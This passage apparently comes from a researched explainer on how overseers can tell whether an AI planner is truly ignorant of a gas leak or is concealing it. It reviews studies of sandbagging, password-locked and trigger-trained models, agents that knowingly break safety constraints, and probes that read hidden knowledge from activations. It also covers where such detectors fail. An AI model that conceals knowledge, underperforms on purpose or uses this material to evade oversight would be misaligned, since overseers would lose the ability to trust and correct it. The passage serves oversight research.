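Blind tests are one way to get a less flattering estimate. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team builds models, some of which deliberately underperform, and tries to evade known detection methods. To win, a second team must find the underperforming models without flagging the honest ones, and without knowing how the first team trained them. Avoiding false positives also matters at the plant, where an overseer determined to find concealment could easily mistake ignorance for it.

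### Signs of concealment in unrelated writing

All these methods require the overseer to know what to ask about. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) instead looked for general signs that a model is hiding something. They prompted or further trained models to conceal a harmless topic, such as athletes or cities, unless given a password. They then asked the concealing models and the unmodified ones for short stories unrelated to the topic, and trained a small language model to tell the two sets of stories apart. This black-box test uses only a model's output.

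In the realistic version of the test, the classifier had seen neither the audited model nor the hidden topic before. Its accuracy at identifying models fine-tuned to conceal knowledge was still above 95%, compared with 50% for guessing. That fine-tuning had also made the models' writing less fluent and more repetitive, so the classifier may have been detecting these flaws rather than the concealment.

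Concealment by an instruction in the prompt left the writing largely intact. The classifier was at most 73% accurate, even when trained on stories from the audited model itself, and it failed in most cases on unseen models and topics. Ten computer science students were right 64% of the time about concealment by instruction and 70% of the time about concealment by training, but they seldom agreed on individual stories.

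Across versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, the classifier also became less accurate at detecting concealment by instruction as model size increased, but concealment by training remained easy to detect. For Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, the classifier gave every story the same label, even after it was trained on stories from the model under test. Using a larger classifier did not help.

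A verdict of "honest" from a classifier that always returns the same label leaves the floor at 1/11. The same verdict from a classifier with 98% accuracy, the average for concealment by training, would lower the floor to about 0.2%. The study does not support using that figure for a large model that follows an instruction to conceal. The figure may also not hold for concealment learned in a long, careful training run, because such training could damage the writing less.

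The researchers tried only one kind of classifier, mostly on short stories, so the result does not prove that concealment by large models is undetectable. It also matters less to an overseer who controls the prompt and can read or remove the instruction. Outside auditors often cannot do either, so Ashok and colleagues want developers to release model weights.

### What "I did not know" is worth

A planner that is concealing what it knows can also claim that it did not know of the leak, so the claim alone is weak evidence. A confession seems more informative, because a system that is hiding something has no obvious reason to make one, but some models confess falsely. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked several models 11 yes/no questions about whether they deliberately underperform on tests. Llama 3.1 8B falsely admitted to it on six questions and Llama 3.3 70B on three. Three other models that had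 not been trained to underperform made no false admissions. Before relying on a confession, the overseer should check how often the same model confesses falsely.

The answer can also depend on whose work the model is told it is judging. When Casademunt and colleagues asked their smaller model whether its own last answer contained falsehoods, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. When they told it that another model had written the same answers, it judged them nearly as well as an uncensored model did. An overseer could therefore show the plan to a copy of the planner, say that someone else wrote it, and ask whether its statements are true. This would catch a false statement about valve 7, but not a plan that never mentions the valve.

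An honest report can still be wrong if the system misjudges what it knows. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, had ten open models estimate their chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly before they answered it. Without special training, the estimates had almost no relation to the models' accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). Training raised the correlation to 0.73 on topics left out of the training. However, on questions far from the training material, the estimates mainly followed how consistently the model chose the same option, and they were much too high when it reliably chose the same wrong one. A planner that trusts last year's certificate every time would probably overestimate its chance of being right in the same way.

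These ten models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and larger ones may assess themselves more accurately. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes work in which GPT-5, unlike GPT-4o, could report on its own decision processes about as well as people can. It also describes work in which long reasoning improved a model's answers but worsened its self-assessment.

A detailed account of what is missing can be misleading too. Sahoo trained a model to name the gap in its knowledge, list the concepts it would need and propose a search. The model produced a well-formed statement 99.46% of the time, but the overlap between its text and the concepts it should have named barely improved, from 0.042 to 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the planner fills in a form headed "information not available", the overseer should still check whether the entries identify the information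 that is actually missing.

### Confident wrong answers

Models also differ in how readily they admit ignorance at all. In August 2026, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, tested 14 models on 3,000 questions designed to lie beyond what they knew. The questions concerned invented people and places, events after the models' training, obscure facts, and values that the researchers had blacked out of a document. The results for seven of the models show the range:

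| Model | Admitted ignorance or hedged | Gave a false answer without qualification | Match between confidence and accuracy (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 11% | 0.58 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 16% | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 32% | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 39% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 54% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 63% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 65% | 0.30 |

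GPT-4o mini gave a confident false answer to about two questions in three. If a planner built on it reports that valve 7 is sound, the answer may be a guess made without any information about the valve. The same answer from a planner built on Claude 4.5 Haiku would be more unusual, and more likely to have a specific source. GPT-5.4-mini seldom answered "I don't know", but its stated confidence predicted its accuracy better than most models' did, so asking it for a numerical confidence rating may reveal more than its answer alone.

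The differences are probably somewhat smaller than they look, because they were larger under the automated labels than under human judgement. The test also excluded answers with written reasoning, which a planner would normally use.

The questions about blacked-out values most closely resemble a missing entry in a maintenance log. Şenol and colleagues ranked Nova Pro, an Amazon model, first of the 14 models on these questions but tenth on those about invented people and places. Claude 4 Sonnet came first on the invented people and places and eleventh on the blacked-out values. How readily a model admits gaps in general knowledge is therefore a poor predictor of how it will handle gaps in a log. The models almost always found the value once the researchers had put it back, so poor reading does not explain the false answers.

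A wrong answer does more harm at the plant than an admission of ignorance. "Condition unknown" gives the crew a reason to take a gas reading, whereas a false "valve 7 is sound" suggests that they don't need one. The wrong answer is also harder to interpret, because it may express a false belief, a guess or a lie. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports cases in which a model is highly certain of a wrong answer although other tests show that it knows the right one, so even high confidence does not establish a false belief.

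The overseer can narrow this down by asking the planner what it based its answer on. If the planner cites last year's certificate, and that certificate is in its input, a false belief becomes more likely, although a planner hiding what it knows could cite the same document. If no such certificate exists, the planner was probably guessing, and it may have had no view about the valve until somebody asked.

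## Inferring ignorance from what a system chooses

The planner scheduled the weld before anyone asked it about valve 7, so questioning cannot have influenced that choice. When a welder lights a torch beside a gas leak, an inspector will usually conclude that he did not know about the gas. The same argument can be made about the planner:

1. If the planner had known of the leak, it would have avoided the weld.
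2. It did not avoid the weld.
3. Therefore it did not know of the leak.

The argument is valid and the schedule proves the second premise, so only the first premise is open to doubt. That premise is easy to believe of a welder, who would be in danger from the fire. For the planner, it assumes that the planner cares more about preventing a fire than about finishing the job, that it had an alternative to the weld, and that any knowledge of the leak would have affected its choice.

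A single choice rarely shows whether these assumptions hold. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), people explained an agent's route past several food shops without knowing its tastes or whether its beliefs were accurate. Their explanations included ignorance (it did not know one doughnut shop was open), false belief (it wrongly believed the noodle shop was open), and preference (it preferred the other doughnut shop).

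### When a system that knows goes ahead anyway

If developers rewarded the planner only for short shutdowns, it could know about the gas and schedule the weld anyway, because a fire would not count against the plan. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much less an observer can predict without knowing an agent's objective. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the observer wants to predict its choice for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has changed. The AI's preference for the first treatment over the other can range from −1 to 1. If the observer knows that the AI pursues patients' health, its past behaviour shows that this preference is at least −0.4. If the observer knows only that the AI's measure of success agrees with health in at least 90% of healthy patients, this lower limit drops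 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the limit is −1, the lowest possible value, so the observer learns nothing from the AI's past behaviour.

Bellot and his co-authors also derive limits on how much harm an agent expects its decisions to cause. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where the observer watched it. An overseer at the plant would have trouble relying on this assumption, because the dispute is about whether the planner predicted the effect of the weld.

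Even a planner that gives weight to avoiding fires may have no safe way to complete the job. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tests this with pairs of scenarios that share a goal but differ in whether the agent can achieve it safely. Frontier models acted unsafely 5–7% of the time when a safe way existed and 27–40% of the time when none did. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, acted unsafely on 58–83% of items. Removing the oversight check before an action took effect made 52.3% of previously safe cases unsafe.

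These rates affect how much the weld reveals. Let p be the initial probability that the planner knows of the leak, r the probability that it schedules the weld if it knows, and q the probability that it does so if it doesn't know. Then:

```
P(knows | weld) = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·q)
```

Suppose that p is 50% and that an ignorant planner always schedules the weld. If r is 6%, as it is for a frontier model with a safe alternative, a scheduled weld lowers the probability that the planner knows about the hazard to 6%. If r is 33%, as it is for a frontier model without a safe alternative, the probability falls to 25%. If r is 70%, it falls to 41%. These figures are only a rough guide, because some of the unsafe actions in *AURA-Eval* may come from models that missed the risk.

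Competing instructions have a similar effect. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives agents performance targets that conflict with ethical, legal or safety constraints. Some agents acted unethically when there seemed to be no acceptable way to reach the target, then correctly identified their actions as unethical afterwards. Some broke the constraints without being told to. A planner with a Friday deadline for the pump could likewise know about the gas and weld anyway.

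A system may also know about a hazard but not use that knowledge when it chooses. The models that Tang and colleagues tested usually recognised a risk when asked about it but seldom avoided it when they had to act, so inferring ignorance from their behaviour would often have been wrong.

Concealment reverses the first premise. A planner that wants to hide the leak has a reason to keep the weld where it is, because moving it would prompt the overseer to ask why. That reason gets stronger the more the overseer relies on the planner's choices to detect what it knows.

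### Belief defined by action

Ward, Everitt and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, define belief in a way that refers only to behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent believes a proposition if:

- it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and
- it would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false.

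The second condition excludes choices that do not depend on the proposition. Under this definition, a planner that would schedule the weld even after reading a leak report does not believe that valve 7 is sound.

Sahbane and his co-authors illustrate the definition with a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The defender knows its own strength, but the attacker sees only whether it defends or retreats. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets two points for escaping attack, and one point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. A weak defender therefore gets two points by defending, because it escapes attack, but only one by retreating, because it is attacked. So every defender defends, and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. Under the definition, an attacker facing a weak defender falsely believes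 that the defender is strong, because it doesn't attack, just as it wouldn't if it had seen that the defender was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the defender was weak.

The weak defender shows why the definition is a poor test for ignorance. It has observed that it is weak, but because it would defend no matter what it had observed, the definition implies that it has no belief about its strength. This is not a problem for defining deception, which requires only that the deceiver does not believe the falsehood. But an overseer who took the absence of such a belief as proof of ignorance would conclude that every system that consistently conceals a hazard is unaware of it.

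The definition also fails to distinguish unawareness from false belief. A planner that never considered a leak schedules the weld. It would have done the same after reading that the valve is sound, and it would have moved the weld after reading of a leak. Under the definition, it therefore counts as believing that the valve is sound, just like the planner that trusted last year's certificate.

### Comparing choices with one clue changed

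The definition suggests an experiment. The overseer keeps the planner's original instructions and files and prepares versions that differ only in one clue, meaning one piece of evidence for the hazard:

- **Added:** a new line in the log reports gas escaping at valve 7 in pump bay C.
- **Reversed:** the same line reports that a test found no gas there.
- **Removed:** if the original files contain evidence about the valve, such as the log entry for V-007, the overseer deletes it.
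- **Control:** the new line reports a leak in a distant bay where nobody will weld.

The overseer runs each version many times because a language model's output can vary. The control shows whether any alarming line would have changed the plan. The table gives the main patterns, assuming the control does not change the plan.

| Original case | Leak report added | All-clear added | What the pattern suggests |
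|---|---|---|---|
| Weld | No weld | Weld | The planner acts as though the valve is sound. It is unaware or has a false belief, unless it is concealing. |
| Weld | Weld | Weld | A leak report does not affect this choice, so the choice does not show what the planner knew. |
| No weld | No weld | Weld | The planner acts as though gas is escaping, and probably knows or suspects it. |
| No weld | No weld | No weld | The planner avoids bay C for another reason. |

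The first row supports the argument from choice. This planner avoids the weld when it has a plain report of a leak, so it must give the hazard enough weight, have an alternative and be able to connect the report to the plan. The overseer can also estimate r and q from the runs. If the planner schedules the weld in 3 of 20 runs with the leak report and in 19 of 20 without any clue, then by the earlier formula, its choice to schedule the weld lowers the probability that it knew of the leak from 50% to 14%. This estimate applies to knowledge as plain as the added line, so it may be too low if the planner had to infer the leak from a log, a drawing and a work order.

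The overseer can delete the old certificate to distinguish unawareness from false belief. If the planner then requests a gas reading or moves the weld, it was relying on the certificate, which points to a false belief. If it does neither, unawareness is more likely, although the planner may assume that valves are sound unless something suggests otherwise.

In the second row, the lack of change shows that the report did not alter the choice, but not that the planner missed the report or failed to understand it. The planner may have read it and not cared, had nowhere else to weld, failed to connect it to the work order, or kept the weld to hide what it knew. The overseer can test some of these explanations by changing something else and repeating the comparison. If the leak report changes the choice once a second bay is available, the planner had probably read it before and lacked an alternative.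 If the report changes the choice once it stands next to the work order, the planner had probably failed to connect the two.

A small number of runs can also miss an effect. If the planner schedules the weld in all 20 runs that include the leak report, its true rate of avoiding the weld could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Concealment is harder to test this way, because the added line gives the planner the information and also shows anyone who reads its input that the planner has it. A planner that hides what it learns from unmonitored sources might still respond correctly to every clue the overseer adds. The first row is therefore strong evidence against indifference but weaker evidence against concealment.

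A developer that has saved a system's input can run the same comparison after an incident, such as the 2026 Claude attacks. The overseer must know of the hazard to write the clue.

### How well choices track beliefs

The comparison assumes that a model's choices follow from something like a stable belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with nine models on screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They gave each model 500 cases per task and 16 prompts per case. Three prompts asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. The researchers then tried to explain all the answers with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For decisions, they used

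```
logit P(act | z) = α + β · logit(z),   β > 0
```

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). A positive β means that a model becomes more likely to act as its belief grows, and α and β together set the degree of belief at which it is equally likely to act or not.

For the most capable models, the belief inferred from one kind of answer predicted the other kind well. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and they often needed more confidence to act when the same decision was framed as a bet. An overseer who rewords a case for a weaker planner may therefore mistake an effect of the wording for a difference in what the planner knows.

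These results somewhat support the assumption that knowledge affects choice, at least for capable models making single decisions. They do not contradict Tang and colleagues, who tested older models on tasks that required them to act. Smolin and Wilder leave longer tasks to future work, and the models they tested had no evident reason to hide a belief.

Beliefs also differed between runs of the same model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning. So a fresh copy of the planner may reach a different view of bay C than the copy that scheduled the weld. If the overseer has the original chain of thought, restarting copies partway through it should reproduce the original state more closely. This does not work for a clue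 the planner would have read before it began reasoning, because the saved reasoning was written without that clue.

### Recovering an estimate from either-or choices

An overseer may want to know how likely the planner thinks a fire is, not only whether a report changes its plan. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent contain a world model, meaning a set of estimates of what each action will lead to. The theorem concerns an agent that can pursue any goal from a large set, including goals of the form "achieve A or achieve B". To have the best chance of success, the agent should choose whichever of A and B it can achieve more reliably. An observer can change A and B step by step, note where the agent switches, and work out the probability behind its choices.

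Suppose the planner controls a simulated copy of bay C that resets after every fire. It must carry out 10 welds, and before starting it chooses whether to aim for at most k fires or for more than k. The table shows what two planners would choose, one that thinks each weld has a 30% chance of causing a fire and one that thinks the chance is 1%.

| k | Chance of at most k fires at 30% | Choice | Chance of at most k fires at 1% | Choice |
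|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | More than 0 | 90.4% | At most 0 |
| 1 | 14.9% | More than 1 | 99.6% | At most 1 |
| 2 | 38.3% | More than 2 | over 99.9% | At most 2 |
| 3 | 65.0% | At most 3 | over 99.9% | At most 3 |

The first planner switches between k = 2 and k = 3. An observer who sees only the choices can conclude that the planner estimates the risk of fire per weld at between about 26% and 35%. The second planner chooses "at most" every time, which shows only that its estimate is below 6.7%. With 100 welds instead of 10, the same choice at k = 0 would show an estimate below 0.7%.

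The theorem gives a general limit on the error:

```
|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

- P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, here that a weld in bay C leads to a fire.
- P̂ is the estimate that the observer recovers from the agent's choices.
- n is the largest number of successive steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and must be greater than 1.
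- δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

If P is 30%, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 6.8 percentage points. If P is 1%, the error is at most 1.5 points, which is larger than P itself, so an agent that treats a fire as impossible would satisfy the bound. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with limited foresight or skill need not learn about rare outcomes at all. Many serious hazards are rare, so general competence is weak evidence that an agent knows about any one of them.

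The result fails for agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues show that even perfect choices by such an agent give no useful bound on the probabilities. The plant example suggests why. If the goal is only to avoid a fire in the next step, a planner's choice to cut the pipe cold rather than weld it shows only which method it rates as safer. It would make the same choice whether it put the two risks at 1% and 2% or at 40% and 80%. A goal that spans many welds forces it to compare the risk with a number. A planner that optimises only the next item on the schedule may therefore have no estimate of the fire risk that its choices could reveal.

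Real agents rarely meet the theorem's conditions. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formal bound gave no guarantee, but a simplified version of their method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) develops guarantees for agents that are reliable only at some goals, using goals whose success depends on one particular transition. Such guarantees would suit an overseer who cares only whether a weld leads to a fire. The original theorem also assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, which is false when a leak is hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see everything and to agents that choose partly at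 random.

The competence assumption is a bigger problem for verifying ignorance. The theorem recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent is good at achieving its goals, but a planner that doesn't know about the gas will be bad at goals that involve fires. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this problem by assuming that the agent chooses nearly as well as possible by its own estimates. The variant recovers those estimates, even if they are wrong. If the planner expects no fires when the true risk is 30%, its choices would reveal the mistake. But the variant assumes that the agent has a world model and acts on it, which again requires that its knowledge affects its choices.

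Assigning the goal addresses one weakness of the argument from choice, because a planner that doesn't normally care about fires may still try to predict them correctly if its task depends on it. But every goal in the example mentions fires, which prompts the planner to consider them, just as a direct question would. A planner that is concealing what it knows can also choose as though it expected no fires. Richens and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about what an agent "knows". They add that an agent with a good model of the world may plan badly, in which case the method may underestimate what it has learned.

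### Facts that a character should not know

A system that feigns ignorance has to keep what it knows from affecting its words and choices. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested a related skill by having each model speak as a character in a short scene. The model's input included a fact the character could not have perceived, such as where someone had hidden an object, and also stated what the character could see, hear or understand.

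Zhang wrote 480 scenes, each with a twin that differed only in the hidden fact, which is the same idea as reversing one clue. If the hidden place is the warehouse in one version and the basement in the other, a model that always guesses "basement" will be right in one and wrong in the other. He therefore subtracted the share of replies that named the twin's fact from the share that named the scene's own. The result, which he calls net use, averages zero if the model's guesses ignore the hidden fact and is 100 percentage points if every reply uses it.

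Across 11 open-weight models, net use was high for every way of hiding the fact:

| What the character could not perceive | Net use (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Speech in an unknown language | 35.6 |
| Hidden actions | 60.6 |
| Private messages | 72.0 |
| Speech out of earshot | 74.7 |

Misunderstanding does not explain these results. In a separate prompt, Zhang asked the models, out of role, whether the character could perceive the event. When they answered correctly, average net use was 60.7 points, the same as overall. The hidden fact also affected where four of the models chose to have the character search. When the fact changed from one of two places to the other, the share choosing the new place rose by 49–63 points.

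Other work on simulated people also suggests that pretending not to know something is difficult. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models struggle to "unknow" facts that the person they imitate wouldn't know, and that it can be hard to make them solve a problem by a realistic wrong method. A planner feigning ignorance at the plant would similarly need to make the mistakes an ignorant planner makes.

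An overseer could test this by preparing two versions of the log, one with the leak at valve 7 and one with it at valve 9, and asking the planner where to place the crew's only gas detector. If the planner's placement changes with the leak's location while it denies knowing of any leak, the denial is false or the planner cannot report what influenced it. Comparing many pairs matters because net use cannot show which individual replies relied on the hidden fact.

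If the detector does not follow the leak, what we can conclude depends on the model. Zhang also tested six proprietary models in a smaller set of conditions. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never exceeded 1 point of net use, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 9 points or below. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 35.8 points in one condition, but in another, more reasoning reduced its net use from 26.0 to 3.0 points. The models best able to plan maintenance may therefore also be among the best at keeping a fact out of their behaviour, so finding no trace of the leak in their choices would be weak evidence that they are unaware of it.

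Their restraint was not entirely reliable. When Zhang changed several features of the prompt's format together, net use rose from 0 to 21 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. For Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, changing the layout of the scene's data alone raised net use from 0 to 62 points. An overseer looking for leaks should therefore try several formats before concluding there are none.

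Role-play differs from strategic concealment, however. Zhang's models had no stake in keeping the secret, and the scenes did not penalise them for revealing it, so they may not have tried very hard. Zhang suggests that they revealed it because they had learned from fiction, which often tells the reader what a character misses, and he found that they revealed nearly as much when writing as the scene's author. A planner that conceals a leak to protect a goal might be much more careful. The experiment shows that many models fail to keep a fact out of their behaviour when instructed to, but it does not show how often a model would fail if it had its own reason to hide the fact.

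The results also suggest that an overseer running the one-clue comparison should delete the leak report, and anything else that mentions the leak, from the comparison copy's input. Telling the planner to ignore the report is a less reliable way to see what an ignorant planner would do. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tests a similar instruction, in which nine models had to forecast past events using only what they could have known before a given date. It compares these forecasts with forecasts of events after the models' training, where their ignorance was real, and finds that simulated ignorance is not a reliable substitute. Removing the information worked better in Zhang's study. When he replaced each hidden event with only what the character could observe, average net use in the open-weight models fell from 60.7 points to zero.

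## Looking for the knowledge inside the model

A planner that hides its knowledge of the leak when it speaks and acts may still have traces of that knowledge in its activations, and an overseer with access to the network can search for them. Police examiners face a similar problem with suspects who deny everything, and one of their methods now has a counterpart for language models.

### The Concealed Information Test

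The Concealed Information Test looks for signs that a suspect recognises details of a crime. If a thief took a gold watch, the examiner asks what the thief took and reads out a list containing the watch and decoys, such as a diamond ring and a pearl necklace, while sensors record sweating, breathing or heart rate. People respond more strongly to things that have special meaning for them. An innocent suspect has no reason to single out the watch, so someone who responds most strongly to the true detail in question after question probably knows about the crime. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, contrasts this with the better-known polygraph test, which asks outright whether the suspect did it. That question can alarm honest people as much as liars, and no bodily response is specific to lying.

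The psychologist David Lykken ran the first prominent trial of the method in 1959. Students acted out a murder, a theft, both or neither, and Lykken measured the electrical response of their skin to six questions about each crime. The true detail in each question scored two points if it drew the largest response and one point if it drew the second largest. Lykken classified a student as guilty of a crime if the total for that crime was above six. This correctly classified 44 of the 50 cases in which a student had committed the crime and all 48 cases in which the student had not.

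In *The validity of psychophysiological detection of information with the Guilty Knowledge Test*, Ben-Shakhar and Elaad later combined 80 laboratory studies and found a large average effect. According to *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test*, the tests in that analysis detected 83% of people who had the knowledge and wrongly flagged 4% of those who did not.

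A strong response is better evidence of knowledge than a weak response is of ignorance. An examiner can make a false accusation very unlikely by adding questions. If a test has six questions, each with five equally plausible answers, an innocent suspect has a one in five chance of responding most strongly to the true answer on any one question, and about a one in 15,600 chance of doing so on all six. The examiner can't do the same calculation for a guilty suspect who doesn't respond more strongly to the true answers, because that suspect may never have noticed the details, may have forgotten them, or may be biting their tongue at every wrong answer to even out the responses.

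Ben-Shakhar reports only two field studies, both on Israeli police cases. Both show the same imbalance, with the test missing far more guilty suspects than it wrongly flagged innocent ones. The table applies Bayes' theorem to the error rates, assuming a suspect is initially as likely to have the knowledge as not.

| Setting | Missed despite knowledge | Flagged without knowledge | Probability of knowledge if flagged | Probability of knowledge if not flagged |
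|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory average | 17% | 4% | 95% | 15% |
| First police study | 42% | 2% | 97% | 30% |
| Second police study | 20% | 5% | 94% | 17% |

The police figures may understate what the method can do. Examiners asked each suspect only roughly two questions, right after another polygraph test that may have dulled the responses. The method also depends on what people remember. In experiments that Ben-Shakhar describes, people who took the test a week or two after a mock crime had often forgotten minor details, such as a picture on the wall, but still responded to central ones, such as the weapon. A leak report on one line of a long log may also be a minor detail.

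Asking "Is valve 7 leaking?" points the planner to the right valve. The overseer can avoid this by listing valve 7 with three decoys. If the planner picks out valve 7, it probably already had information about that valve. But the list still raises the subject of leaks, so the planner's choice does not show whether it was considering the leak when it scheduled the weld.

### A recognition test for language models

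Dingeto adapted the method in a preprint of September 2026. His Probe of Internal Recognition replaces the suspect's skin response with a reading from the network, which processes text in a series of steps called layers. It works as follows:

1. On questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything, record the activations at the last word or word fragment of each option, at one chosen layer, as a list of numbers, x. The average difference between the correct option's x and that of the wrong ones is the recognition direction, w.
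2. On a new question, score each option by how far its x extends along w. The option with the highest score is the one the model recognises.
3. Subtract the score of the answer the model actually gave from the highest score. The difference, D, is large when the model recognises one option but gives another.

In symbols, with K the set of known questions and k the number of options in each:

```
w   = (1/|K|) · Σ over questions in K of [ x_correct − (1/(k − 1)) · Σ x_wrong ]
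r_j = x_j · w                  (score of option j)
D   = max_j r_j − r_given      (divergence)
```

The dot in the second line means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. In it, w is (2, 1). The overseer asks two planners which valve is leaking, and both answer "valve 3".

| Option | Informed planner: x | Score | Uninformed planner: x | Score |
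|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve 3 | (1, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Valve 5 | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Valve 7 | (2, 1) | 5 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Valve 9 | (1, 1) | 3 | (1, 1) | 3 |

The informed planner recognises valve 7 and has a divergence of 5 − 2 = 3. The uninformed planner's divergence is 1, because some option always scores highest, even if only by chance. The overseer therefore needs a cut-off above which a divergence counts as a sign of concealment.

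The probe's accuracy of 70–87% on concealed answers, against 28–40% on unknown ones, came from eight models that Dingeto had only instructed to give answers they knew were wrong. The probe also worked on models trained to conceal what they knew. It was 85% accurate on a model that answered wrongly unless its input contained a trigger, and 93% accurate on a model that other researchers had built to show its abilities only after a password. Its accuracy on concealed answers was lowest, at 63%, for a model trained to imitate a weaker one. That result may matter most for the plant, because natural-looking mistakes would help a planner feign ignorance.

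The method needs little preparation. Ten known questions were enough for 82% accuracy on the main model, and a direction fitted to weapons-related questions worked nearly as well on general knowledge as one fitted to general knowledge. An overseer could perhaps fit the direction on ordinary engineering questions before asking about valve 7. However, a leak report in the planner's input might show up differently inside the model than the stored facts Dingeto tested.

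A probe can also score well without detecting the model's knowledge. When a question has only two options and the model always lies, a probe can score almost perfectly by detecting the option the model chose and picking the other one. One such probe scored 0.985 in Dingeto's tests. It fell to chance when he fitted it on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones, whereas the recognition probe passed the same check.

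To find out whether models use the signal, he added the recognition direction to the activations at a wrong option:

```
x_j ← x_j + α·w
```

Here α sets the strength of the push. The main model then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% after a push in a random direction. Pushing in the direction that normally produces the option's letter had no effect. So the recognition direction influences the answer rather than merely reflecting one the model has already chosen. But the effect was modest, and Dingeto could not show that the model needs this direction to answer correctly.

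### What an AUC of 0.72 means for a single verdict

Dingeto reports how well the divergence separates concealed answers from unknown ones as an AUC (area under the curve). An AUC of 0.72 means that a randomly chosen concealed question has a higher divergence than a randomly chosen unknown question 72% of the time. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

The overseer has one reading about one valve, and no pair to compare. We can estimate how informative that reading is by assuming that the divergences of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, with the cut-off halfway between their peaks. We start from the earlier worked example, in which many failed questions left a 9.1% probability that the planner was concealing the leak rather than ignorant of it.

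| Model under test | AUC | Correct verdicts in either group | Probability of concealment if not flagged | Probability of concealment if flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.72 | 66% | 5% | 16% |
| Locked behind a password | 0.89 | 81% | 2% | 30% |
| "Circuit-broken" (trained to disrupt its own processing of forbidden topics) | 0.85 | 77% | 3% | 25% |

With a detector whose AUC is 0.72, an overseer who accused every flagged planner of concealment would be wrong five times out of six. A stricter cut-off that flagged only 5% of ignorant planners would detect 20% of the concealing ones. But even the weakest of these detectors lowers the floor from 9.1% to about 5%, which repeated questioning alone could not do.

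Asking several questions on the same subject would help much more. If a detector with an AUC of 0.72 averaged 25 independent readings, it would be correct about 98% of the time. The overseer at the plant may have only one leak to ask about, but a developer checking whether a model is hiding its knowledge of weapons biology can ask hundreds of questions, although the detector's errors on them are unlikely to be fully independent.

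The overseer could also combine the probe with outward signs, such as the model's confidence in its answer. For the password-locked model, this raised the AUC from 0.89 to 0.93. Outward signs work best when a concealing model gives its false answers with low confidence. In Dingeto's experiment on a single model, the AUC of a detector that used only output probabilities fell from 0.99 to 0.68 as the false answers became more confident, while the AUC of the internal detector stayed near 0.95. The detectors had to distinguish concealed answers from honest ones, which is easier than distinguishing them from ignorant ones.

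Unlearning weapons-related knowledge lowered the main model's recognition score from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions it had never been able to answer. A second run, aimed only at cybersecurity, lowered the score on that subject to 34%, while biology fell from 91% to 68% and chemistry from 76% to 51%.

The unlearning method in these runs distorts the model's activations on the chosen subject, so the knowledge may be gone, or the probe may no longer be able to read it. A different method, which penalises unwanted answers, had much the same effect on one model and a weaker effect on another, so distortion is probably not the whole explanation. Dingeto also points out that when a probe finds nothing, the knowledge may have been erased or the model may never have had it.

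### Activation fragmentation

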